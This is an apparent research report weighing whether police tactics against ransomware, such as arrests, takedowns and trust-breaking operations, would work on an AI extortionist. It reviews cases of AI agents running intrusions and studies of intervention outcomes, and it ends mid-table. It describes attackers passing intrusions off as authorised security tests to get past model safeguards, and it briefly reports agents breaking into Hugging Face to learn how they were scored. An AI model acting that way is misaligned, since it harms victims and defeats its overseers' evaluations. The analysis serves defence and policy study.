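# Do counter-ransomware tactics depend on human weaknesses that an AI extortionist would lack?

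## What do counter-ransomware tactics act on, and which AI extortionist is meant?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The word now also covers extortion by people who steal data and threaten to publish it, even if they don't lock it. Victims have included hospitals, government ministries and a fuel pipeline company. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public trail, so outsiders can roughly estimate the total paid. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) cites estimates by the tracing company Chainalysis of $220 million in ransoms for 2019, $567 million for 2022 and $1.1 billion for 2023. The paper's own dataset holds 1,013 Bitcoin addresses that probably received ransoms, totaling $917 million. The median payment was $254,000 and the mean was $905,000.

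Police, governments and security companies fight ransomware by seizing the criminals' servers and money, and by exploiting their greed, pride, fear and mistrust. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so they can carry out tasks with many steps, can now do much of an attack. So it matters how much these defences depend on the attacker being human.

### How the business works

Much of the ransomware trade uses a model called ransomware-as-a-service. An operator writes the ransomware and runs the payment system and the leak site, where the group names victims and publishes the data of those who do not pay. Affiliates break into victims' networks and share the ransom with the operator. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, describes operators as typically salaried and affiliates as paid on commission. *Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence by Network Forensic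 Analysis* (2026) also describes a support desk that helps affiliates with technical faults and advises them on getting the largest ransom. Counts of active groups vary widely by source, and Radu (2025), in *Countering Ransomware*, cites figures between 75 and 238.

An attack begins when the affiliate breaks into the victim's network or buys access from an access broker, a criminal who sells only that. Most break-ins are opportunistic, according to Radu, and rely on outdated software or on remote logins protected only by a password. Once inside, the affiliate spreads through the network, copies out whatever looks valuable and encrypts the files. Doing both is called "double extortion". Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, cite an earlier finding that victims pay ransoms 5.5 times as large when the attacker has also stolen data.

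A victim considering payment then often hires a professional negotiator, who haggles with the affiliate through a portal the operator provides. If the two sides agree, the negotiator buys and sends the cryptocurrency. If the deadline passes without payment, the victim's name goes up on the leak site, usually followed by the data.

The operator and the affiliate split the ransom payments. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, describes how LockBit, for some years the most prolific group, has leased its ransomware to affiliates since 2020. LockBit advertised an 80/20 split in the affiliate's favour, and the payments that Cable and colleagues traced largely fit that. The split varied more in other groups, and Netwalker's affiliates kept anywhere from 50% to 95%. Across groups, affiliates tended to keep a bigger share of bigger ransoms. They have some bargaining power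 because they can take their skills to another operator.

The cash-out comes last, when criminals turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend. *Inside LockBit* (2025) traces a small part of each ransom to long-lived addresses, presumably the group's own, and the rest to two very busy addresses. Each of those two has handled more than 200,000 bitcoin and appears to belong to an exchange. Cable and colleagues found that only 42% of the ransomware addresses they studied sent money to a mixer, a service that pools and shuffles coins to hide their trail.

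All of this works only if victims believe that paying will get their files back and keep their data private, and affiliates believe that the operator will pay them and protect their names. Many affiliates earn little for the risk they take. In ITPro's *LockBit leader revealed*, an analyst went through police figures on LockBit's 194 affiliates. Of these, 46 never built an attack, 29 never got a victim to negotiate, and 39 negotiated but got nothing, so at most 80 ever earned a ransom.

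### Human levers and structural levers

The main tactics against ransomware are quick to list.

- Arrest: police detain gang members, from money mules up to leaders.
- Sanctions: governments freeze a named person's assets and ban that person from travelling.
- Takedown: police seize or disable a group's servers or domains.
- Seizure of funds: police confiscate ransom money, or ask an exchange to block it.
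- Decryption tools: police and security companies give victims the means to unlock their files without paying.
- Infiltration and psychological operations: investigators get inside a group to read its messages and copy its files, or feed its members information chosen to embarrass, frighten or divide them.

INTERPOL's *Counter Ransomware Interventions 2024* (2024) also counts insurance, mandatory reporting and safer software design as interventions, but these change the behaviour of victims and software makers more than that of attackers.

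Researchers already have ways of sorting these tactics. Meurs and colleagues use situational crime prevention, a criminological theory in which offenders weigh effort and risk against reward. Arrests and sanctions raise the offender's risk, blocked funds and free decryption tools cut the reward, and a takedown raises the effort. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues grade an operation by its severity, its scope, how long its effects last and what signal it sends. Both schemes were built for human criminals, and "risk" in particular means something different for an attacker that nobody can imprison.

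For the question of AI, it is more useful to divide tactics into human and structural levers. A human lever works through a person's fear, pride, greed, mistrust, error or private spending. A structural lever works through something any extortionist needs, such as servers, software, money or credibility with victims. A tactic is structural if it would still work on an operator that never made mistakes, felt fear, mistrusted anyone or bought anything for itself.

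| Tactic | What would still work on such an operator | What would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | Removing a person the operation cannot replace | Fear of being next; capture after a slip |
| Sanctions | Pressure on exchanges that handle ransoms | Travel bans, frozen personal savings, public shame |
| Takedown | Loss of servers, data and working time | Worry about what the police found |
| Seizure of funds | Loss of money needed for servers and tools | Loss of money meant for a house or a car |
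| Decryption tools | Tools made from keys on a seized server | Tools that exploit a programmer's mistake |
| Infiltration and psychological operations | Copying of keys, code and records | Embarrassment, suspicion, quarrels |

Prison stops even a person who fears nothing, so arrest does not work purely through fear. But arrest requires a body to lock up, and police often have to wait for the suspect to do something unwise. The ITPro analyst mentions criminals whom police caught when they left Russia on holiday.

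Whether a decryption tool depends on an operator's mistakes varies with where the tool comes from. Meurs and colleagues report that a free tool was possible for the Prometheus group's ransomware because its random number generator was weak. An operator that never erred would not have left that flaw. Infiltration also relies only partly on mistakes. Risky Business' *LockBit is ripe for disruption* retells how the security researcher Jon DiMaggio got a long look inside LockBit, partly because the group left him in its chat channel after he failed an interview for a coding job.

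The operator in the test is hypothetical, since real AI agents often make mistakes. Imagining an operator without the weakness helps identify which part of a tactic depends on that weakness.

In practice the police often use both kinds of tactic at once. On 20 February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners announced Operation Cronos, their campaign against LockBit. According to the NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, they had taken over the system through which affiliates built their attacks, and had taken down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. The effect was structural, because affiliates lost these tools however calm they were. But the same seizure gave the police a mass of records about the people who had worked with LockBit, and the agency's head, Graeme Biggar, told them so, saying "we know who they are, and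 how they operate". This gave even affiliates whose own servers were untouched a reason to lie low.

The police intended both effects. Monica Kello and Richard Harknett interviewed NCA officials for a chapter in MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues' *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), and learned that the agency had set out to break trust between LockBit's owners, its coders, its affiliates and its victims. In RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, Gavin Wilde and Emma Landi likewise say that the downtime from takedowns spares some victims and the intrusion makes criminals distrust one another. This makes it hard to tell which effect weakened a group. If it shrinks after a takedown, the cause may be the lost servers, fear among its members, or both.

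### Three kinds of AI extortionist

People use phrases like "AI ransomware" for three quite different attackers.

An AI-assisted gang is a human group with better tools. The security company ZeroFox describes an example in *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), in which a criminal used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to build software that gets past victims' security programs. One part of the toolkit chose its own next steps when exploring a network, but it reportedly picked them from a fixed list, without using a language model.

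A launched agent is an AI that a person starts and then leaves to run. The nearest thing to a documented case is JadePuffer, a June 2026 attack that the cloud-security company Sysdig assessed as the first extortion operation run entirely by a language model. But CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the agent did not carry out every step, and Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports a colleague's view that a human was still directing the model. If that colleague, Aaron Walton, is right, JadePuffer falls somewhere between an AI-assisted gang and a launched agent.

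An autonomous AI extortionist would be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, acting for itself. It would choose its victims, attack them, negotiate and spend the proceeds with no human directing or owning the operation. JadePuffer was not an extortionist of this kind.

Tactics that exploit human weaknesses still apply to the people behind an AI-assisted gang, who can be as vain, greedy and frightened as any other criminals. But if AI agents take over the work of affiliates, the gang may need fewer people, leaving the police fewer relationships to undermine.

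A launched agent also has an owner who chose to start it and presumably expects to be paid. The police can arrest the owner, and sanctions can make the money hard to use. But an agent that already holds funds and pays for its own servers might continue its attacks after the arrest, and it would then pose much the same problem as an autonomous AI extortionist.

### What an AI would escape, and what it would not

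One answer for the autonomous case is that the AI would escape most of the tactics that have worked, because it takes no holidays and has no name to protect. LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, was so sure of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. After police revealed it in May 2024, other criminals mocked him and kept their distance. It is hard to see an equivalent for software. The best support for this answer comes from Kello and Harknett, though they were not writing about AI. The NCA's lead officer on Cronos told them that technical takedowns tend to have only a short-term impact, and they attribute the lasting damage to the attack on trust and reputation. If that is right, an AI working alone would be vulnerable mainly to technical takedowns. However, their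 evidence is a single case, and much of it comes from officials who ran the operation.

The opposite answer is that an AI needs servers and money like anyone else. It has to keep stolen data somewhere, talk to victims over some channel and receive payment at some address. INTERPOL notes that ransomware operations rely heavily on infrastructure when they encrypt and extort. The groups in Meurs and colleagues' dataset that gave up had most often lost a leak-site server. An AI would also have to pay for the expensive processors that a large language model runs on, which a human criminal doesn't need. It would need credibility too, because a company has little reason to send a quarter of a million dollars to an unknown program that may not keep its word. The usual objection, which Wilde and Landi attribute to sceptics of takedowns in general, is that the police are playing "whack-a-mole" with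 sites and servers that criminals soon replace. How reassuring this answer is therefore depends on how fast an AI could replace what it lost, and whether it could do so without human help.

An AI extortionist may also have weaknesses that human gangs lack. Scholes reports that JadePuffer's agent stored no decryption keys and gave no bitcoin address, so a victim willing to pay would have had nowhere to send the money and would have got nothing back. ZeroFox judged in 2026 that the attack code autonomous agents write is unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that do not work. These failures give defenders little reason for confidence, because Walton thought the human behind JadePuffer looked unskilled, and a better agent or operator could quickly fix both of JadePuffer's faults. Other weaknesses may last longer. If the agent runs on a company's model, the company can close its account.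 A defender may also be able to use prompt injection, which means planting a sentence in a file that the agent reads as an order and a human attacker would ignore. This is possible because language models take in instructions and information through the same stream of text.

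## How much of an extortion attack has AI run by itself?

AI agents have searched networks, moved from machine to machine and encrypted data without a person choosing each step. But in the extortion cases investigators have described so far, the evidence suggests that people picked the victims, and there is no sign that an agent bargained with a victim or handled a ransom. JadePuffer, from June 2026, is the nearest case to a full attack by an AI.

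### What JadePuffer's agent did

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's own report on the case, describes two targets. The first was an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The server had a known flaw that lets outsiders run code without logging in. The second, an organisation's database server, was the real target.

The agent searched the Langflow server for anything valuable, including keys to AI services and cloud accounts, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network and got into a file store that still had its default password. When the store returned data in a different format from the one the agent had requested, the agent rewrote its code to read that format. It also set the server to contact a command server every 30 minutes.

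The agent then connected to the database server with an administrator's password. That machine also ran Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent attacked Nacos in several ways at once, including by creating an administrator account for itself. Its first login to that account failed, apparently because its code had stored a blank password. Within 31 seconds it had sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and created it again by another method, and 11 seconds later it logged in. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, work out the cause and write the fix.

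Next, the agent encrypted all 1,342 settings that Nacos held, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It displayed the randomly generated encryption key once but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already backed up their contents to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had copied anything there.

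The agent's code and behavior, as well as its speed, are evidence that a language model carried out the attack. The agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code, full of comments explaining its choices. Language models write such comments by default, but people rarely do in throwaway code. The agent also acted on planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text, along with Clark's mention of a "jail" around the files the agent wrote, suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy. If so, the attack is good evidence that an agent can exploit a well-known vulnerability, but poor evidence that it can get past a careful defender.

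### What the human did, and where the money would have gone

Clark largely agrees with Aaron Walton, whom Scholes quotes, that a human was still directing the model. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says a person set up the operation, chose the victim, and provided the command server and a server for stolen data. The database password probably came from a person too, since Sysdig never saw the agent find it in the victim's systems.

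So Clark and Walton differ mostly in emphasis. Neither points to a step that a human took once the agent was running, and the timing makes one unlikely during the login repair. But Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions to the agent, which might have been one sentence or a detailed plan.

The ransom note, which Clark reproduces, contains a Bitcoin address, contrary to Walton's account. Bitcoin's developer documentation uses the same address as an example, so it probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model may have reproduced it from memory. The address also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and somebody moves each deposit out immediately. Clark could not tell whether the wallet belonged to the operator or to a stranger. A victim could therefore have paid the ransom, but the money might have gone to someone other than the extortionist.

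The operator fixed the lost-key problem within weeks. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a second attack on the same Langflow server in July. This time the agent had purpose-built ransomware, aimed especially at trained AI model files. Clark estimates that each model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild. The ransomware protects its encryption key with a second key, and only the operator should be able to undo that protection, so a victim who paid could in principle recover the data. The ransom note gave no payment address but told victims to email for instructions, using the same contact address as in June.

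In July, the agent also solved a harder problem than a failed login. It could not download the ransomware to the server, so it looked for another way to run the program outside the container, the sealed-off compartment where Langflow ran. It wrote and revised six scripts, and in under five and a half minutes it had a version that Clark considers working. Clark does not say how many files this attack locked, and it is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the ransomware.

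### Gangs that hand over the middle of the attack

Ransomware gangs have used agents more narrowly. The clearest example is Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora. The security company Sophos recovered the gang's records from the AI coding tool Cursor in August 2026. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the gang gave agents working logins, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and moved between machines with little human input. In some networks they gained administrator rights over the whole Windows domain, and Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its leak site. People kept control of the break-in and the ransomware deployment.

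The attackers also intervened during the intrusions. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find a quieter method. The attackers described the intrusions as authorised security tests to get around the models' safeguards. They used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, as well as Cursor's own.

Other accounts of the group are consistent with this. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes the agent starting work only after it had received a login or an existing route in. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K*, which draws on a server that an Aur0ra affiliate had left open to the internet, describes AI-assisted planning but presents the negotiation as one between a victim and the operator, who agreed a payment through the group's negotiation panel. CloudSEK and the tracing company TRM Labs followed that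 payment into a laundering network that handled money from several victims.

For 3AM, another ransomware group, investigators had to infer from the timing of commands which work a person did and which a model did. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, which the security company Bitdefender published in November 2026, describes how an affiliate broke into a British school's network and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one part of it 49 seconds later, and rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally take longer over a complete rewrite than over a small change. Across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however big the change was, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks this pattern would fit a person choosing each new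 task and a model handling the retries.

This is weaker evidence than Sysdig has for JadePuffer. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it cannot rule out a person copying text between a model and the victim's network. Forty seconds is probably long enough for that, while the gaps in JadePuffer's login repair were only 11 to 19 seconds.

The AI agents that have attacked the most companies with the least supervision stole card details and did not extort anyone. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal who ran agents almost unattended against hundreds of online retailers. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the criminal launched 105 attack projects, and at least 27 companies were compromised to some degree. Two companies lost at least 600,000 card details between them. Sela's team at Gambit Security recovered the criminal's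 server, so it could check some of the agents' claims of success against the stolen data and against card-stealing code on the retailers' websites.

If agents can do this to retailers, the technical side of extortion is unlikely to stop them for long. But unlike a card thief, an extortionist has to persuade the victim to pay and be able to return the data. In one of Sela's cases, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which would leave an extortionist with nothing to return.

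### What the 84% figure counts

These cases look few beside an October 2026 statistic that AI had a part in 84% of ransomware attacks. Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems, based the figure on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*. The figure therefore counts victims' answers, and nobody examined the attacks to produce it.

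The definition is also very broad. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the 84% as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". That figure may simply be the sum of two narrower ones in the report, the 40% of respondents who were victims of an "AI-based" attack and the 44% who said that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. The 40% is more relevant, because an attacker can exploit a victim's AI system without using any AI to do it. Even the 40% could cover anything from a phishing email drafted by a chatbot to an attack like JadePuffer's.

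Most victims also have little way of knowing what the attacker used. Bitdefender's investigators went through the 3AM attack command by command and still could not identify the model or determine where it ran. In a Proofpoint survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 65% of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. The examples were more convincing phishing, impersonation and password theft, all of which a human gang can do with a chatbot's help. The MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew the working paper behind an earlier figure of about 81% after security experts complained that it offered no evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

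The security company NCC Group counted 894 ransomware cases in July 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Ransomware Hits 2026 Peak*. The extortion cases in which investigators have shown an agent doing much of the intrusion are a tiny fraction of that number. Others have surely gone unnoticed, since part of the evidence on Aur0ra came to light only because an affiliate left a server open.

### Which stages AI has done unaided

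In the table below, "unaided" means that an agent carried out the stage and chose the steps itself, even if a person launched the agent and picked the victim.

| Stage | Documented unaided? | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Yes in card theft, partly in extortion | Agents broke into online retailers almost unattended. JadePuffer's agent used a known flaw, but had its main target's password from elsewhere. |
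| Spread | Largely | Aur0ra's agents moved through networks with little human input, using logins that people had given them. |
| Encryption | Yes | JadePuffer's agent encrypted 1,342 settings and lost the key. |
| Negotiation | No | JadePuffer's notes gave an email address. An Aur0ra victim settled with the operator. |
| Collection | No | There is no known payment to JadePuffer, and the owner of the wallet is unknown. |
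| Laundering | No | Investigators traced an Aur0ra payment into a laundering network, with no sign that AI ran it. |
| Reinvestment | No | None of these cases involved an agent spending a ransom. |

The four "no" entries partly reflect what investigators can see. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines, but bargaining and laundering happen largely on the criminals' side. A gang could have a model write every message to a victim without the victim noticing. Neither bargaining nor laundering looks especially hard for an agent, since a negotiation is an exchange of messages and software can move cryptocurrency.

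Some of the pressure on victims requires a person to be physically present. In the Semperis survey, 19% of respondents reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, and 37% reported threats against the family or friends of staff. These figures also rest on victims' own accounts. An AI agent could send the threats by itself, but it would have to hire someone to go to a building.

The AI-assisted gang is the best documented of the three kinds of AI extortionist. Aur0ra is one and 3AM is probably another, and a criminal had already used Anthropic's Claude to run an extortion campaign in 2025. JadePuffer is the only extortion case that comes close to a launched agent. Its agent seems to have worked alone from the first search of the Langflow server to the ransom note, but a person had prepared the attack, and it is unclear who or what would have answered a victim's email. All of these cases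 still involved a person the police could look for.

Nobody has documented an autonomous AI extortionist. The closest precedent is probably the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI was scoring them, and they were not after money.

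## Which police interventions have been followed by the end of a ransomware group?

In the first systematic comparison of police interventions against ransomware groups, Meurs and colleagues found that groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a leak-site takedown and two of the nine that did not. But by the paper's own dates, only four groups clearly stopped around the time of a police action, and in all four cases the police had also arrested people or copied records about them.

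### Seventeen cases with a live leak site

The study covers 12,250 victims that 134 groups named on their leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. For each group, the researchers searched the web for five types of intervention: arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and takedowns of leak-site servers. They found 36 interventions, or 29 after merging those that were part of the same operation. The list is probably incomplete, since interviews with experts turned up two arrests the searches had missed.

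A group counts as stopped if it named no more victims after the intervention, and as rebranded if it returned under a new name. In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or rebranded before the intervention. The other 17 cases had the following outcomes.

| Intervention | Live cases | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
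| Frozen cryptocurrency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryption tool | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takedown | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and decryption tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, decryption tool and arrest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to rank the tactics. If takedowns made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide in their favour about 12% of the time. *Ransomware UT PhD offers new insights*, the University of Twente's summary of Meurs's doctoral thesis, also reports that no type of intervention is significantly more effective than the others.

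### The seven endings

The table does not name the groups, but the study also lists the dates of each intervention and of each group's last victim. Checking the table against these dates shows that some of the seven endings are doubtful.

The study seems to be wrong in listing one group as "stopped" after sanctions, because all five sanctions it covers came after each group's last victim. The listed group is probably BlogXX, which named its last victim in January 2023, a year before governments sanctioned anyone over it.

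Another group, Egregor, seems to be counted twice, once for the arrests and once for the takedown. Police arrested some of its affiliates on 10 February 2021, the day it named its last victim, and took down its site six days later. The group had already stopped naming victims by then, so the takedown can't have been the cause.

DarkSide named its last victim on the day its site went down in May 2021, but Meurs and colleagues could not establish whether the police took the site down or the group did so to cover a rebrand. DarkSide's members apparently continued as BlackMatter and later as ALPHV (also called BlackCat).

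That leaves NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive, plus Egregor counted once. The study records arrests in all four cases, but SC Media's *Impact of Hive ransomware disruption assessed* reports that police arrested nobody during the January 2023 takedown of Hive. The FBI had been inside Hive's network since July 2022 and had given more than 300 decryption keys to victims under attack, according to ITPro's *FBI's landmark takedown of Hive ransomware 'unlikely' to land significant impact*. The FBI also seized the group's communications and information on 250 affiliates. Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware* reports that a day after the takedown was announced, several people linked to Hive had deactivated their profiles on three crime forums.

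No group in the data clearly ended because it lost only its servers. Trigona came closest to losing only its servers when Ukrainian activists took down its site in October 2023, and it went on to name 13 more victims. ALPHV also kept operating after a takedown and the release of a free decryption tool. An AI extortionist with no human partners would be in much the same position as these two groups, with servers to lose and nobody to arrest. Two cases are very little evidence, but they don't support the idea that seizing a leak site is enough to end a group.

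### The groups that carried on

Meurs and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the number of victims among groups that continued (p = 0.143), although their abstract says these groups had fewer victims afterwards. The number fell for some groups and rose for others. Cl0p had named 66 victims before police arrested six people in June 2021, allegedly from its money-laundering side, and it named 464 afterwards. Avaddon went from 23 to 173 after a free decryption tool came out.

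These before-and-after totals cover unequal periods, which makes some of the falls look far too large. LockBit named 1,574 victims before the February 2024 operation and 19 after it, a drop of 99%, but the data end 13 days after the operation. Daily rates, calculated using the study's figures for an earlier arrest, fell by a bit under half, from about 2.7 victims a day in the eight months before the operation to about 1.5 a day in the 13 days after it.

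Even the 1.5 is hard to interpret, because weeks or months can pass between a break-in and a listing, as Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* points out. The attacks on some of the 19 victims may have begun before the police acted. ALPHV counts as having continued, but it closed within days of the data's cut-off date, apparently to cheat its affiliates.

Leak-site listings are an imperfect measure of a takedown's effect. Criminals choose what to advertise there, as WeLiveSecurity notes, and victims who pay quickly may never appear. If a takedown convinced victims that paying was pointless, more would refuse, and the group might list more names while earning less.

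### What would have happened without the police

The study also lacks a realistic comparison with groups that the police left alone. The researchers found that seven endings out of 17 was significantly different from zero (p < 0.001). But zero would be the right baseline only if ransomware groups never stopped on their own, and they often do. The paper cites a Chainalysis estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020.

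The 70-day figure would be the wrong baseline too. Police tend to target groups with many victims and with large victims, and these groups had usually already lasted much longer than average. Arrests, for example, came on average 399 days after a group's first victim. A group that has survived for over a year is presumably less likely to shut down in the next month than one that appeared last week. A fair test would compare each group with similar groups that police had not targeted.

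Survival models do roughly this. Medical researchers use them to study how long patients live, and the most common is the Cox proportional hazards model. The "hazard" is the risk that a patient who is alive today dies in the next short interval. For a leak site, it is the risk that a site still online today goes offline tomorrow. The model, in the form that *Attributing Hacks* (2016) applies to hacked websites, is

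hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* describes something about the site, such as whether its group has suffered an arrest, and each *w* measures how much that matters. Raising *e* to the power *w* gives the "hazard ratio". If an ordinary site had a 0.5% chance of disappearing on a given day, an arrest with a hazard ratio of 3 would raise that to 1.5%. The analysis also includes sites still online when the study ends, because they lasted at least that long.

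*Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025) applied this model to the leak sites of 176 groups between December 2019 and March 2025. The study covers external shocks (police interventions such as arrests, takedowns and seizures of money) and internal shocks (such as leaks and disputes with affiliates). The first stage estimated how likely each group was to suffer a shock, given its organisation and visibility. The second estimated how shocks affected the lifespan of its leak site. Both kinds of shock shortened it, and groups that suffered both fared worst. Highly visible groups drew police attention earlier, and internal disputes were hard to predict.

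This is a better design than the 2024 study's, but the talk's published abstract gives only the direction and ranking of the effects, not hazard ratios. The ranking alone doesn't show that police pressure and feuds reinforce each other, because separate risks multiply in a Cox model. If a police operation doubled the hazard and a feud also doubled it, a group with both would face four times the hazard even if neither strengthened the other's effect. Reinforcement would require a combined effect larger than that product.

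A leak site's uptime is also a flawed measure of a group's survival, because taking down the site ends its uptime whether or not the group survives. Unless the model treats a site that soon returns as having survived, part of the apparent effect of takedowns is true by definition.

The "external" and "internal" categories only partly match structural and human weaknesses, so an AI would not necessarily escape the internal half of the danger. An arrest comes from outside but may work by frightening those still free, and a leak from inside can expose code and keys, which would harm any extortionist, human or AI. Police can also cause internal disputes by making members suspect one another. Still, the result suggests that an AI working alone, with no affiliates to quarrel with, would avoid the combination that shortened a site's life the most.

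### Ending a group without reducing ransomware

Both studies follow individual groups, but a group can disappear without any fall in the number of attacks. In the fourth Pharos report on ransomware, Smeets and colleagues therefore separate an operation's effects on the targeted group from its effects on the wider criminal trade. Their framework also covers the severity, scope, duration and signal of an effect, and how easily it can be reversed. They apply it to operations against REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit, and conclude that differently designed operations generally have different patterns of impact, and that publicity is a poor guide to impact.

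REvil illustrates the point about publicity. It faced five interventions, more than any other group in the 2024 study, but four came after its last victim, in October 2021. Ransomware overall fell sharply after police arrested REvil members that November. However, S-RM (2024), a consultancy, notes that the fall coincided with the usual lull around Orthodox Christmas, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted the trade for much of 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the arrests caused.

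Emotet was a network of infected machines that supplied ransomware gangs with access to victims' systems. Disabling a supplier can hurt many gangs at once, but Emotet returned about ten months after police took it down in January 2021.

The operation against Hive had a strong effect on the group, whose leak site never came back. *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, from the think tank interface, suggests judging an operation against its goal. By that standard, giving victims decryption keys would have been worthwhile even if Hive had survived. LockBit continued to name victims after the operation against it, so the case for calling that operation a success rests more on the signal it sent to other criminals.

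The effect on ransomware as a whole is less encouraging. A later SC Media analysis describes more groups listing roughly the same number of victims in total, as affiliates lost trust in the biggest groups and moved to new ones or worked alone. Qilin, a minor group in 2022, was one of the main beneficiaries. The total has since grown. S-RM reported a then-record 984 new victims in the last quarter of 2021, while NCC Group counted 749 incidents in May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026). The two firms may count differently, but hardly by enough to explain a monthly rate more than twice as high.

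Much of this displacement depends on affiliates taking their skills to another group. An autonomous AI extortionist would have no affiliates, so shutting one down might prevent more attacks than shutting down a gang does, provided that no copy of it survived.

### Servers, fear or reputation

Before analysing the data, Meurs and colleagues interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts. Nine expected the takedown of a leak site to have only a symbolic impact. In the data, however, groups stopped most often after takedowns. The experts may have been too pessimistic. The paper cites earlier research in which police officers underrated the effect of police work against offline crime.

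Another possible explanation is that the experts were right about the servers and takedowns work in some other way. One of the nine, a police officer, thought a takedown "simply damages their reputation". A colleague stressed criminals' uncertainty about how much the police know. If so, a takedown could end a group that had a spare server ready, because the people who worked with it would be too afraid to continue.

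Every takedown removes a server and alarms the people who used it on the same day. The 2024 data record only that the listings stopped, so they cannot show whether the loss of the server or the alarm was responsible. More cases of the same kind would not help much.

By "reputation", the officer could mean a group's standing with victims or with affiliates. Damage to its standing with victims would hurt an extortion business whether people or an AI ran it. Turning affiliates against a group works through the people it relies on, so it would not affect an AI that worked alone.

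Better data could tell them apart, because each explanation predicts something different.

| If a takedown works through | What should happen afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Lost servers | Attacks drop at once and recover as the group rebuilds |
| Victims' doubts | Attacks continue, but a smaller share of victims pay |
| Affiliates' fear or mistrust | Attacks drop even among affiliates who lost no servers, and stay low after the rebuild |

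The cleanest comparison would be between cases in which police seized servers but said nothing about the people involved and cases in which they named people but left the servers running. A similar comparison might be possible within the LockBit operation, in which police seized 28 servers from affiliates but had records on 194 affiliates. If affiliates who lost no servers quit as often as those who did, the seizures probably didn't make them quit.

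Police do not choose their tactics at random, which weakens any comparison between them. They are more likely to boast about an operation that gave them a lot of information, and such an operation would probably have done more damage even without the boasting. Meurs and colleagues recommend that police vary and randomise their interventions to stop criminals adapting. Randomising would also make the results much easier to interpret.

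Researchers now have more cases to study. *Analyzing Ransomware Leak Site Data* (2026) draws on more than 27,000 posts by 325 groups, over twice as many as the 2024 study had. *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) reports that the research group Virtual Routes added 24 entries to its tracker of countermeasures in one update, 20 of which concerned July to September 2026. But leak sites don't show who carried out an attack or what share of victims paid. To find out, researchers would need to combine the listings with traced payments and the affiliate records police have seized.

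## How far do leaks and feuds inside gangs explain their collapse?

In Meurs's survival analysis, internal disputes shortened the lives of leak sites. But of four prominent groups that suffered a leak or a feud between 2022 and 2025, only Conti was thriving beforehand. The other three, ALPHV, Black Basta and LockBit, were already in trouble, and LockBit survived.

| Group | Who exposed it | Its state beforehand | What followed |
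| --- | --- | --- | --- |
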